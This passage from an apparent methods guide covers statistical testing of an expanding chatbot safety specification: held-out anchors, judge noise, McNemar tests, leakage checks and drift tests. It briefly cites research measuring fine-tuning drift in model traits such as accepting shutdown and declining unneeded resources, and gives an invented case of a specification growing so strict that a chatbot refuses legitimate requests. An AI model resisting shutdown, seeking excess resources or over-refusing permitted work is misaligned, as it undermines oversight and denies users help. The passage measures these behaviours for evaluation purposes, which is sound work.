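*a* depends on the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and *b* on the test's power, the probability that it detects a real rise. For a fall from 95% to 90% agreement, *p₀* is 0.05 and *p₁* is 0.10. With a 5% risk of false alarms (*a* = 1.645) and 80% power (*b* = 0.842), the project needs 150 anchors, or 170 with a correction that NIST recommends. For 90% power, it needs 221, or 241 with the correction.

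The invented project's 200 anchors are in between. If the project raises an alarm at 16 failures, it will do so 4% of the time when true agreement is 95%, and 86% of the time when true agreement has fallen to 90%. With 100 anchors and an alarm at ten failures, it would detect that fall only 55% of the time. It has the same 55% chance of detecting such a fall among the acceptable anchors alone.

These figures assume a fixed standard of 95%, but in practice a project compares two rounds on the same anchors, and only anchors whose result changes provide evidence of a difference. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the arithmetic for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same arithmetic applies to two rounds of a specification. To detect a fall from 95% to 90% with 80% power and a two-sided test, the project needs about 150 anchors if 5% of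 them start to fail and none recover. It needs about 306 if 7.5% start to fail and 2.5% recover. With the same share of results changing as in that second case, 200 anchors could reliably detect only a fall of about six points or more. If the project used different anchors in each round, it would need 432 per round to detect the five-point fall.

An exact version of this test is limited for small types because, as *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out, at least six results must change in the same direction before the difference is significant at the 5% level. Six of the 20 directory anchors would have to start failing, and a type with five anchors could never reach significance. Reviewers can still read a failed anchor without waiting for significance, and for rare types they will usually learn more from the failures than from the test.

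### Stating the smallest detectable change

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) gives an example of how to report such limits. The instrument measures models rather than specifications, checking whether fine-tuning (further training on new data) has changed a model's tendencies, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or accepts being shut down. For most traits, Kaplan uses 30 questions with six paraphrases each, has each model answer all of them twice, and compares the share of acceptable answers before and after a change.

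Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions on a trait Kaplan calls self-interest (whether a model declines resources it doesn't need), the smallest detectable change was about three percentage points for a model that nearly always gave the acceptable answer. For models with more varied answers, it was 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a five-point change would take 50 to 140 questions.

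The six paraphrases of a question provide less information than six separate questions would, because the answers to them tend to be correlated. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the invented project's anchors were that closely correlated, 200 of them would provide only as much information as about 67 independent ones, which is another reason to collect different situations rather than reworded ones.

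An overall score can also hide a drop in a single trait. In an early run, Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and tested seven traits. The overall score changed by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. That estimate was rough, with an interval from about 7 to 30 points, and a later test with new questions measured a drop of 12.

Kaplan's numbers don't transfer to a specification, because most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. With anchors, the responses are fixed and the judge is the main source of randomness. The invented project can still follow the same practice. Before round 1 begins, it can have its judge apply the round 0 specification to the anchors twice, count how many verdicts change between the two runs, and state the smallest fall it can detect.

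### What holding seeds back costs

Each example held out as an anchor leaves one fewer seed for generation. Wang and colleagues argue in *Self-Instruct* that more diverse seeds lead to more diverse and better tasks. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this, finding that models trained on less diverse sets of generated school mathematics problems were less accurate. The number of seeds seems to matter less consistently. *CRAFT Your Dataset* (2024) compared datasets grown from 8 and from 32 human-written examples. Accuracy on biology questions rose from 74.31% with 8 to 79.85% with 32, but results on the other three tasks hardly changed. *SynthesizRR* (2024) reports that more human-written examples generally helped. All of these experiments measured models trained on the generated data, so they are only indirect evidence about a specification.

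Each extra anchor improves detection less than the one before. If the invented project moved another 50 seeds from generation to testing, it would halve its generation seeds from 100 to 50 but lower its smallest detectable change by only about 11%. If it moved 100 anchors the other way, it would double its generation seeds but lose much of its ability to detect a five-point fall. Using 100 seeds for generation and 200 for testing is therefore reasonable, though not the only reasonable choice. No split helps much with a rare type. Even if 25 of the 30 directory seeds became anchors, a perfect score would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 11%. Reviewers would do better to verify 40 new directory cases and hold them all back, which would lower that bound to 5%.

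Rotating the split seems to avoid the trade-off. The project could divide its seeds into three groups of 100 and expand three times, each time generating from two groups and testing on the third, so that every seed serves as an anchor once. But seeds can't test an expansion that drew on them, so each test group needs its own expansion from round 0, with its own filtering and human review. One run of Rehan's prompt-writing system costs $2–3 and takes 30–60 minutes, so human review may cost more than computing.

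Rotation produces three specifications and shows how well the method works on average and how much the result depends on the choice of seeds. That choice mattered a great deal in McIntosh and Curran's word lists. Rotation doesn't test a specification that combines all three, because combining them would leave no seeds to serve as anchors. It is therefore most useful in a trial of two or three rounds, to choose a generating model or a filter. The specification that people will use needs a single split and fixed anchors.

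### How anchors leak, and how to check

The simplest leak is an anchor appearing in a generation prompt. A script may sample from the file with all 300 seeds, or a developer may paste in a failed anchor and ask the model to repair the rule. To detect this, developers can log every prompt, add a unique code to each anchor's record, and search the log for both the anchors' text and their codes. Rehan uses similar codes, such as a fake social security number, to detect whether an agent has disclosed private data. Searching for codes won't find an anchor that somebody has retyped or summarised.

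Near-duplicates among the seeds can put the same case on both sides of the split, and comparing the wording finds few of them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched training data for programming problems that were equivalent to test problems but worded differently. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found. To find them, they searched for texts with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), then used a model to judge each pair. The second stage is necessary because even among the most similar pairs, only 60–85% were duplicates. The model identified at least 96% of fully equivalent pairs but missed up to 30% of those in which one problem contained the other. With only 300 seeds, people can judge the pairs themselves. Comparing each seed with its five nearest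 neighbours before the split gives them at most 1,500 pairs to check.

A model that has never seen an anchor can still write the same case by chance, and this becomes more likely as the specification grows. The anchor then tests less, because the judge can find a nearly identical case in the specification. After each round, the project can run the two-stage search on the new examples inside the sealed environment, mark the anchors that have a match, and report the score with and without them. It shouldn't delete the matching examples from the specification, because the anchors would then shape the expansion.

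Leaving out the marked anchors may not remove the whole effect. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning set, its accuracy also rose by about 20 points on the other half. A specification doesn't change the judge's weights, so the effect may be much smaller here.

Finally, people can leak information from the held-out tests. A developer who reads that the directory anchors failed and then adds a sentence about directories to the generation prompt has leaked information without copying any text. To limit this, someone outside the development team can run the tests and report only the number of failures by type, although the team can still learn something about the tests from these numbers if it tests often. When developers need to read failures to understand them, they can follow Rehan's rule for systems in use, under which a failed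 hidden test becomes a visible one.

To check for this kind of leak, the project can randomly split the anchors into two halves before round 1 and let developers read failures from only one half. If the score then rises only on that half, the developers have fitted their prompts to the cases they read. With 100 anchors in each half, only a large gap would be convincing.

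## Testing each round against the held-out examples

To test a round, developers have to work out the expanded specification's verdict on each anchor, because checking form alone would miss most errors. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) examines 1,495 incorrect formal specifications that language models wrote for logic, constraint and planning problems. 82% of them ran without an error message, so a filter that only checked whether they ran would have accepted them.

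### Three ways to work out a verdict

The most direct test is to have a judge apply the round's rules to each anchor without seeing the reviewers' verdict. This can reveal a missing exception, an overly broad rule or a conflict between two rules, provided that the fault reverses the verdict on at least one anchor. A single pass over the invented project's 200 anchors takes 200 model calls, one per anchor.

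In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that judges largely follow the rules they receive rather than their own sense of what is acceptable. They had three Claude models grade reports about security problems in made-up cloud systems. With six hand-written yes/no checks, the judges passed 96–100% of the correct reports. With twelve model-generated checks, they passed 0–4% of them, mostly because those checks required content that wasn't part of the task. When the judges received no checks, they passed 75–100% of the reports that had missed a planted problem.

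Developers can therefore run the judge once without any specification. Some anchors will pass anyway, such as one in which a chatbot gives a stalker somebody's home address and reviewers judged the response "unacceptable". Developers can still use these anchors to detect a rule that wrongly permits the response, but not to detect that the rule against it is missing.

Another method takes less compute because it needs no judge. A program converts the anchor and all the expanded examples into embeddings, finds the examples most similar to the anchor (seven, say), and takes their majority verdict. The result is the same every time if the embeddings stay the same. The vote can reveal wrong verdicts among the generated examples, sometimes before the majority changes. If the vote on an anchor goes from 7–0 to 4–3, the examples near it are worth checking.

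However, the vote does not use the written rules, and similar texts can have opposite verdicts. An example in which the chatbot gives out a former colleague's address may be the closest match for one in which it declines to. The vote also means little if even the nearest examples are about something else, so developers should record how similar those examples are.

The third way uses templates and tests the seeds used for generation, not the anchors. In *VeRA*, Cheng and colleagues have a model turn each mathematics problem into a template with blanks, a generator that fills the blanks, and a program that computes the answer. Given the original values, the program must return the known answer. In the problem about Alice's apples, the program subtracts the apples she gives away from those she has, so it must return 3 when she has 5 and gives away 2. If a check fails, the model receives feedback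 and can try again, up to 20 proposals in all.

Of 100 hard competition problems, 63 passed all the automatic checks on the first proposal and 89 passed within 20 proposals. Conversion cost about $100 for 1,319 school problems and about $11 for each problem from another competition. Expert auditors then solved 220 competition items themselves and accepted all of them, including 209 new variants. When the model changed the calculation, there was no known answer to check against, and the auditors at first accepted only 75% of 2,299 problems. The rate was probably lower partly because a new calculation is harder to get right than new numbers.

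The invented project could write a template such as "a user asks for [person]'s [detail] because of [reason], and the chatbot [response]", with rules that derive a verdict from the details in the blanks. The rules would have to return the reviewers' verdict when given the seed's details. This would catch a rule that contradicts the example it came from, but a wrong rule can still match one example. In the apple problem, a program that added 1 to the number of apples given away would also return 3. Since code can rarely determine whether a response is acceptable, a template check is at most a useful filter within a round, and the project still needs a judge and anchors.

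### Keeping the judge fixed

If the judge changes between rounds, developers can't tell whether a new failure comes from the specification or from the judge, so they have to freeze the model version, its settings and the whole prompt, including the instructions for combining rules. In another experiment, Asgari and colleagues had a judge apply ten checks to responses that human annotators considered faithful to their sources. 41% of the responses passed when they had to pass every check, and 75% passed when the judge read the same checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict.

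The answer format also affects how much judges differ. When Asgari and colleagues asked judges for a score from 1 to 5 and passed only reports that scored 5, the share of correct reports that passed was 12.5%, 56.2% or 79.2%, depending on the judge. With yes/no checks, the judges differed by only a few percentage points.

A frozen judge may become unavailable. Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare two versions of a Gemini model in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A project should keep the specification from each round so that it can rerun every specification if it has to replace the judge.

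A judge can give different verdicts on the same answers even when the model has not changed. Ayyagari had four judges compare pairs of answers ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the test set. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for another.

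How often a judge contradicts itself also depends on which model wrote the responses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single judge contradicted itself on 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from a Llama model and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5. These studies used older judges, so the invented project relies on its own two runs of the round 0 specification. At a flip rate of 2%, about four of its 200 anchors would change between the two runs.

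Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, so the invented project could run its judge five times on each anchor and use the majority verdict. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time on some anchor, the majority will be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. If the judge is wrong 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong 32% of the time, so developers should mark such anchors as unstable. Five runs on 200 anchors are still evidence from 200 cases, not 1,000, and repeated runs can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

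Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, used this kind of noise to set a threshold. They had a language model repeatedly revise the harness of an AI agent, meaning the prompts, tools and code around its model, and scored each version from 0 to 1 on 48 travel-planning tasks. Scores for the same version typically had a standard deviation of 0.023 between runs. One version scored 0.171, 0.096, 0.176 and 0.190. They therefore averaged four runs per version and treated differences below 0.035 as noise.

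That threshold is slightly more than twice the standard error of the difference between two four-run averages, which is 0.023 × √(2/4), or about 0.016. It would have been 0.07 with one run per version and 0.02 with 16. For a set of web-browsing tasks, where scores varied more, the threshold was 0.064. The 0.035 figure is specific to one set of tasks and models, but any project can calculate its own threshold in the same way.

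Averaging does not remove slower changes in scores. The same version's scores differed by up to 0.05 between nights, so Tian and colleagues compared versions within one night wherever they could. They also remeasured each accepted version before using it as a baseline. In an earlier attempt, a single lucky run set the baseline so high that the next eight candidates all failed. The invented project should likewise rerun the round 0 specification alongside each new round. Running both specifications five times on 200 anchors takes 2,000 model calls per round.

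### Counting losses and gains

The invented project expands its specification for three rounds. The table compares the majority verdicts from each round with those from round 0, assuming that round 0 gives the same majority verdicts each time. An anchor is lost if its verdict was right in round 0 but not in the later round, and gained if the reverse is true. All the figures are invented.

| Round | Correct, all 200 | Correct, 100 acceptable | Correct, 100 unacceptable | Lost | Gained | *p* |
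|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 95 | 95 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 189 | 92 | 97 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 186 | 89 | 97 | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 180 | 83 | 97 | 12 | 2 | 0.013 |

The last column comes from the exact McNemar test, which uses only the anchors whose result changed. If a round made the specification neither better nor worse, each changed anchor would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The test calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then occur by chance. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) gives the formula, with *n* for the number of changed cases and *m* for the smaller of the two counts:

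*p* = 2 × (C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)) ÷ 2ⁿ, or 1 if the result is larger

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. In round 3, 14 anchors changed and the smaller count was 2, so the sum is 1 + 14 + 91 = 106, and 2 × 106 ÷ 16,384 is 0.013.

Before round 1, the project set its threshold at 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.017, because three rounds give three chances of a false alarm. Only round 3 has a *p* below it. The step from round 2 to round 3 would not have raised an alarm on its own, because it lost six anchors and gained none, which gives a *p* of 0.031. With no gains, it takes at least seven losses to fall below the threshold. A project that compared each round only with the previous one would have let all three pass.

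A high *p* doesn't show that a specification is unchanged. Round 2, for example, lost six anchors. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper on deploying language models, suggests also reporting the share of cases whose outcome changed between consecutive versions. For the invented project, that share is 2.5% in round 1, when total agreement fell by only half a point. The paper also notes that this measure misses changes that leave the outcome the same. For example, an anchor may keep its verdict for a new and worse reason. Developers can detect some of these cases by having the judge name the rule it applied.

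With so few changes, developers need the exact test. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* treats the usual approximation as unsuitable below about 25 changed cases. For the step from round 2 to round 3, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.031, but the approximation gives 0.014, which would have raised an alarm. The two methods can fall on different sides of a threshold even when the test set is large. Kotawala found a difference between two models on 10,042 questions that was significant by the approximation (0.049) but not by the exact test (0.054).

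If the project ignored which anchors had changed and compared 190 of 200 with 180 of 200 as if they came from separate samples, *p* would be about 0.06, and even round 3 would pass.

### Separate rates for acceptable and unacceptable cases

All 12 anchors lost by round 3 are acceptable cases. Agreement on acceptable cases has fallen from 95 to 83 of 100, while agreement on unacceptable cases has risen from 95 to 97. For the acceptable anchors alone, with 12 lost and none gained, *p* is 0.0005. The specification has become too strict, and a chatbot that followed it would refuse many legitimate requests. This shift is not visible in total agreement, which has fallen by five points.

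A specification can easily become stricter as it grows. If a response has to satisfy every rule, each new rule is another chance to reject a good response. Asgari and colleagues calculate that ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs will together pass only about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰), if the errors are independent. A reviewer looking at any one of these checks might find nothing wrong with it. A specification that grows mainly by adding permissions could instead drift towards accepting too much.

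With a different mix of anchors, the total might not have fallen. If 180 of the 200 anchors had been unacceptable cases, the same two rates would have raised the total from 95% in round 0 to 95.6% in round 3. Asgari and colleagues found this problem with one of their generated sets of checks, which passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy was 52% on an evenly balanced set, but would be 89% if nine in ten reports were flawed. They warn that developers often build test sets by planting defects, which leads to this kind of mix.

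### Old tests on a changed specification

Anchors can miss errors on new kinds of requests, and *TDAD* gives an idea of how many. Rehan tested AI agents that handled customer support, data analysis, technical incidents and expense claims. Each agent's specification had a first version and a second with two or three changes, such as a new tool or a stricter policy. Rehan ran three trials for each version of the four specifications, for a total of 24.

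When the model revised a prompt for the second version, it had no access to the first version's tests of behaviour that was supposed to stay the same. Rehan then ran these tests on the revised agents, and 97% passed, compared with 78% of the new hidden tests. The gap was widest for customer support, where 94% and 63% passed.

The 97% may be too optimistic, because it covers only the seven revisions out of 12 that passed all their visible tests. In the other five, the model ran out of attempts or faced tests that contradicted each other. A common failure was that repairing one behaviour broke another.

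Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh set from situations unlike the earlier ones, so that the tests also cover new behaviour. In the invented project, after each round, reviewers would judge some new cases from the areas that the specification has just expanded into.

### Planting faults to test the tests

A high pass rate may also mean that the tests are too weak to find anything. To check this, Rehan had a model plant faults in the finished prompts, such as letting an agent skip an identity check or disclose private data to anyone who asked. A separate probe checked whether each fault changed the agent's behaviour. In 87% of cases the model planted a fault that did, and Rehan excluded the rest. He then ran the visible tests on the faulty prompts and counted a fault as detected if at least one test failed.

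The tests detected between 86% and 100% of the faults on average for the first versions of the four specifications, and all of them for the second versions. One fault that the tests missed made the data-analysis agent invent numbers. Another made the incident agent skip the written procedure for a problem, and the tests missed it in both successful trials. Each missed fault showed which behaviour lacked an adequate test.

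The invented project can do the same before round 1. Its developers copy the round 0 specification, plant a fault in the copy, run the anchors and discard the copy. They should test faults in both directions, such as a rule that permits sharing anything in a public directory and a rule that requires written consent for every disclosure. One failed anchor is too weak a criterion, because the judge's noise alone could cause it. If the directory rule reversed the verdict on all ten unacceptable directory anchors, *p* would be 0.002 and the alarm would go off. A fault confined to a topic with only five anchors would not set off the alarm, so the developers would learn which topics need more anchors.

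Rehan's evidence comes from four small specifications, and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, filled every role. The model wrote the tests from the specifications, so a misreading could have affected both the tests and the prompt. Some of the excluded faults may be real blind spots. The model also avoided writing hostile or profane test messages, and Rehan recommends that people write those. Rehan advises running each test ten times, or 50 times for high-risk behaviour, but did not do so in these trials.

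### Two conditions for accepting a revision

Developers can also test a single change before it enters the specification. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) does this for rubrics, the lists of criteria that a judge uses to reward a medical model during training. In one example, a criterion rewards a response that "considers the patient's location". A judge might give credit to a response that only mentions that guidelines differ between regions. A better wording would require the response to ask where the patient lives.

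After each stage of training, a model may propose one such revision. The system accepts it only if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement with reference judgements on 20 held-out cases rises by more than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- A separate review confirms that the new wording preserves the requirement in the initial rubric.

The model that proposes the revision has no access to the held-out responses or the reference judgements. The conditions guard against different errors, since a revision could improve agreement on 20 cases while dropping a requirement that none of them tests, and a faithful rewording could have no benefit. The review always compares the revision with the initial rubric, which serves the same purpose as a comparison with round 0.

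The weak point in the setup that Fan and Yoon describe is that the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, proposes the revisions, reviews them and supplies the reference judgements, in separate calls. Matching its judgements does not show that people would agree, and the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the proposer. The sample is also so small that a complete change of result on one case would move the average by 0.05, more than twice the required gain. Training worked less well when Fan and Yoon froze the rubric, but they did not test the system without either condition, so the value of the conditions is unknown.

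The invented project can use its reviewers' verdicts in place of the reference judgements. If it tested each new rule on the anchors, it should require only that the rule cause no losses beyond the judge's noise and that a reviewer confirm it doesn't contradict round 0. Requiring every rule to improve agreement on the anchors would be too strict, because a good rule about a new kind of request may change no anchor at all. Even with the looser condition, selecting rules one by one by their results on the anchors would gradually fit the specification to those 200 cases. The project therefore runs the anchors once per round and leaves the check of individual rules to the reviewer.

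## Measuring how the expanded set shifts between rounds

To find changes in situations the anchors don't cover, developers can use two-sample tests to compare all the examples a round adds with those from the previous round or with the seeds. These tests calculate how often differences at least as large as the observed ones would occur if both sets came from the same distribution. They don't need human verdicts, so they can cover every example, but they detect wanted changes as readily as unwanted ones.

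Comparing only the newly added examples is better because older ones dilute any change. Suppose the invented project adds 500 examples per round. Among the seeds and in rounds 1 and 2, 50% of the examples concern contact details, 30% finances and 20% a person's whereabouts. In round 3, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The shares for contact details and whereabouts have each changed by ten points among the new examples, but by only about three points in the whole specification.

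Most of these tests were designed for numbers, so developers must first convert each example into a category, a score or an embedding. Zhang and colleagues' catalogue of methods for checking generated data lists the chi-squared and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests for tables and maximum mean discrepancy for graphs, but it lists none of the three for text.

### Comparing categories

The chi-squared test compares how many examples fall into each category:

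χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

Round 2 of the invented project has 250, 150 and 100 examples of the three types, and round 3 has 200, 150 and 150. If both rounds had the same mix, the expected counts would be 225, 150 and 125 in each, which gives a χ² of 15.6. With three categories, a value at least this high would occur by chance only about 0.04% of the time.

With enough examples, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant, so this result doesn't mean that the change is large. If each round had 100 examples with the same percentages, χ² would be 3.1, which is well within the range expected by chance (*p* = 0.21).

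The population stability index, which lenders use to check whether a group of borrowers has changed, measures the size of the change instead:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

For a mix that moves from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30%, the three terms are 0.022, 0 and 0.041, so the index is 0.063. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes a common rule of thumb in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

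These thresholds can mislead because they don't account for the number of examples and categories. If two sets of 100 examples come from the same ten equally common types, chance alone produces an average index of nearly 0.2. Developers can find a suitable threshold by repeatedly shuffling the examples between the two sets and recalculating the index.

The index also becomes infinite if a type is missing from one of the sets, which happens whenever an expansion adds a new type. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each set with the average of the two and always lies between 0 and 1. The distance is 0.11 for the change in round 3. It would be 0.33 if a new type took 20% of the examples and the old shares fell from 50/30/20% to 40/25/15%.

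Both measures depend on how well the categories fit the text. Levit and colleagues, who monitor requests to Microsoft's office software, describe each request along 21 dimensions. A language model assigns 17 of them, such as intent, subject and formality, and code computes the other four, such as word count and language. To check the categories, they had a model write new requests from the category labels and then classified those requests again. At first, the new labels often didn't match the original ones. Merging similar categories and rewriting definitions cut the average mismatch by 44%. The invented project could check its types in the same way, but neither measure would detect a change within a type.

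### Comparing scores

For scores such as length or similarity to the nearest seed, developers can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible score *x*, it compares the share of examples in each set that score *x* or less, and takes the largest gap:

*D* = maximum of |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

Suppose 40% of round 1 examples and 52% of round 2 examples have a similarity of at most 0.8 to their nearest seed, and the gap between rounds is smaller at every other similarity value. *D* is then 0.12. With 500 examples per round, a *D* above about 0.086 is significant at the 5% level, so round 2 has moved further from the seeds. With 100 examples per round, *D* would have to exceed about 0.19 to be significant.

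*You've Changed* (2025) applies this test to psycholinguistic features of generated text to tell language models apart. A project could do the same to find out whether a provider has quietly changed the generating model.

The test handles only one score at a time. An embedding may contain hundreds of numbers, so developers would have to test each one separately and divide the significance threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). *D* also doesn't show which way the scores moved, so developers still have to look at the two distributions.

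### Comparing embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues set out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012), compares entire embeddings at once. If two sets come from the same distribution, an example should be about as similar to those in the other set as to those in its own:

MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

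*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) calculates the similarity of two items as exp(−*d*² ÷ *σ*), where *d* is the distance between them and *σ* is the median distance in the pooled data. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within round 1, 0.58 within round 2 and 0.55 between the two rounds. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is then 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08.

An MMD² of 0.08 means little by itself, so developers run a permutation test. They pool the examples, randomly divide them into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculate MMD². If they do this 999 times and 12 of the results are at least 0.08, *p* is (12 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.013.

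The shuffling assumes that the examples are independent. Examples from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, which can make two batches look different even if the model still generates them the same way. Developers can reduce this problem by shuffling whole batches. They also have to compute a similarity for every pair of examples, about half a million pairs for two rounds of 500 examples and five billion for two rounds of 50,000.

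*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test that takes less computation and suits a small reference set. The test counts how many reference items have another reference item as their nearest neighbour in the pooled data. If the 100 generation seeds and the 500 examples from a round came from the same distribution, about 16.5 seeds would have another seed as their nearest neighbour (100 × 99 ÷ 599). If 40 did, the seeds would be clustering apart from the new examples.

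When Zakharov and colleagues compared human-written and GPT-4-written abstracts, the false-alarm rate of their formula could differ from the intended 5%. Shuffling the labels kept it close to 5%. The failure was clearer in Sodar and Sekseria's (2023) *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction*, which compared sets of news stories after adding sports stories to some of them. With one representation based on word frequencies, MMD gave an average *p* of 0.00 even when no sports stories had been added. Before using a test, developers should therefore randomly split a single round in half many times and check that about 5% of the comparisons raise an alarm.

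### Training a classifier to tell rounds apart

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) turns the comparison into a prediction task. Developers label each example with its round, shuffle the pool, train a classifier on one part, and measure how often it predicts the right round for the rest. If the rounds don't differ, the classifier should be right about half the time, with a standard error of √(1/(4*n*)) for *n* test examples.

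Suppose the invented project trains a classifier on 800 of the 1,000 examples from rounds 2 and 3, and the classifier correctly classifies 60% of the other 200. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the result is 2.8 standard errors above chance. A result this good would occur by luck about 0.3% of the time.

The accuracy also indicates how much the rounds differ. If they differed only in their mix of types, the best possible classifier would be right at most 55% of the time. The 60% accuracy may therefore reflect a further difference, although the five-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. To look for this difference, developers can read the examples that the classifier most confidently assigned to round 3.

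The main drawback is that the test needs a lot of data. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the examples used for training can't be used as test items, and that scoring each prediction only as right or wrong reduces power further. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test on 200 items detects a true accuracy of 60% about 89% of the time, but an accuracy of 55% only 41% of the time. The chi-squared test is much more sensitive to a change in the mix of types alone, because it uses all 1,000 examples and compares the types directly.

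A classifier may also respond to style. Levit and colleagues asked a language model to tell 100 requests written by people from 100 generated ones. It was right on 54%, which is consistent with chance. When the prompt listed typical signs of generated text, such as polished grammar, accuracy rose to 65%, mainly because the model recognised human requests by their typos and similar features. If people wrote the project's seeds, a classifier could distinguish them from generated examples in the same way, even if the situations and verdicts matched.

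### Which tests work with few examples

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on two sets of small images. They altered the sets, for example by adding noise to images, rotating them or removing some images from one category, and measured how often each method detected the change. The table shows averages over all the alterations.

| Method | 100 images | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
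| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on an image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 65% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 53% | 61% | not tested |
| Chi-squared on the image classifier's predicted categories | 22% | 40% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell the two sets apart | 21% | 42% | 51% | 67% |

The best method used the probabilities from a classifier trained to recognise what the images showed. Reducing those probabilities to a single predicted category lost much of the information. For a specification, the equivalent would be the judge's confidence in each verdict, which suggests that developers should record that confidence as well as the verdict.

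Some changes were hard to detect with any method. When only 10% of the images had changed, the best method detected the change 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. For images missing from one category, the figures were 7% and 40%. These methods could similarly miss an expansion that loses a rare exception.

A newer comparison, on text rather than images, also found the trained classifier weak with few examples. In *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) simulated sets of 100 short documents that differed in how strongly the words depended on each other. In one setting with a large difference, the classifier test detected the difference 42% of the time, MMD 55% and a test based on topics 67%. Their own test, which trains a small language model and compares how predictable the two sets are, detected it 85% of the time.

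However, that test raised false alarms 8–10% of the time instead of 5% when Xu and colleagues compared 500 news stories with 500 others on the same subject. It could also miss a difference in content between two sets that are equally predictable. The older methods might have done better with modern embeddings, since Xu and colleagues used word counts for MMD and simple word embeddings for the classifier. For a few hundred examples, the evidence favours simple tests on well-chosen categories and scores, with MMD as a broader check.

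### New situations and changed verdicts

If an expansion succeeds, the new examples will differ from the seeds, and with enough data every test will raise an alarm. Developers therefore need to separate two parts of the change:

P(situation and verdict) = P(situation) × P(verdict given the situation)

Covariate shift, as *MAGDiff* (2023) explains, occurs when the mix of situations changes but the verdicts for similar situations stay the same. Developers usually want this for a specification. If similar situations now get different verdicts, that is drift unless somebody intended it.

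A change in situations can also be unwanted, for instance if a round stops producing a type altogether. Developers can write down the mix they want before the round and compare the result with it. If the invented project had planned for 30% of the examples in round 3 to concern whereabouts, the change would be a success.

Developers look for changed verdicts by comparing the rounds within each type. The invented project counts an example as a refusal if a response that declines the request is judged acceptable, or one that fulfills it is judged unacceptable. Counting acceptable and unacceptable verdicts isn't enough, because the share of unacceptable ones also rises if the model writes more bad responses.

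Rounds 1 and 2 have the same mix of types, so the chi-squared statistic and the stability index for the mix are both 0. But among the 100 whereabouts examples in each round, refusals rise from 20 to 45. A chi-squared test on these counts gives a statistic of 14.2. If the underlying refusal rate hadn't changed, a value at least this large would occur less than 0.02% of the time. This is still clear evidence of a change after correcting for testing three types.

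As with the anchors, a total over all types could hide this change, for example if refusals in another type fell by 25 in the same round. A score based on separate dimensions also reveals little about the links between them, as Levit and colleagues' results show. They generated one set of requests by choosing each attribute independently, which can produce odd combinations such as a legal document in a casual tone. That set scored 0.897 for similarity to real use, almost as high as the 0.917 for a set that preserved many of the links.

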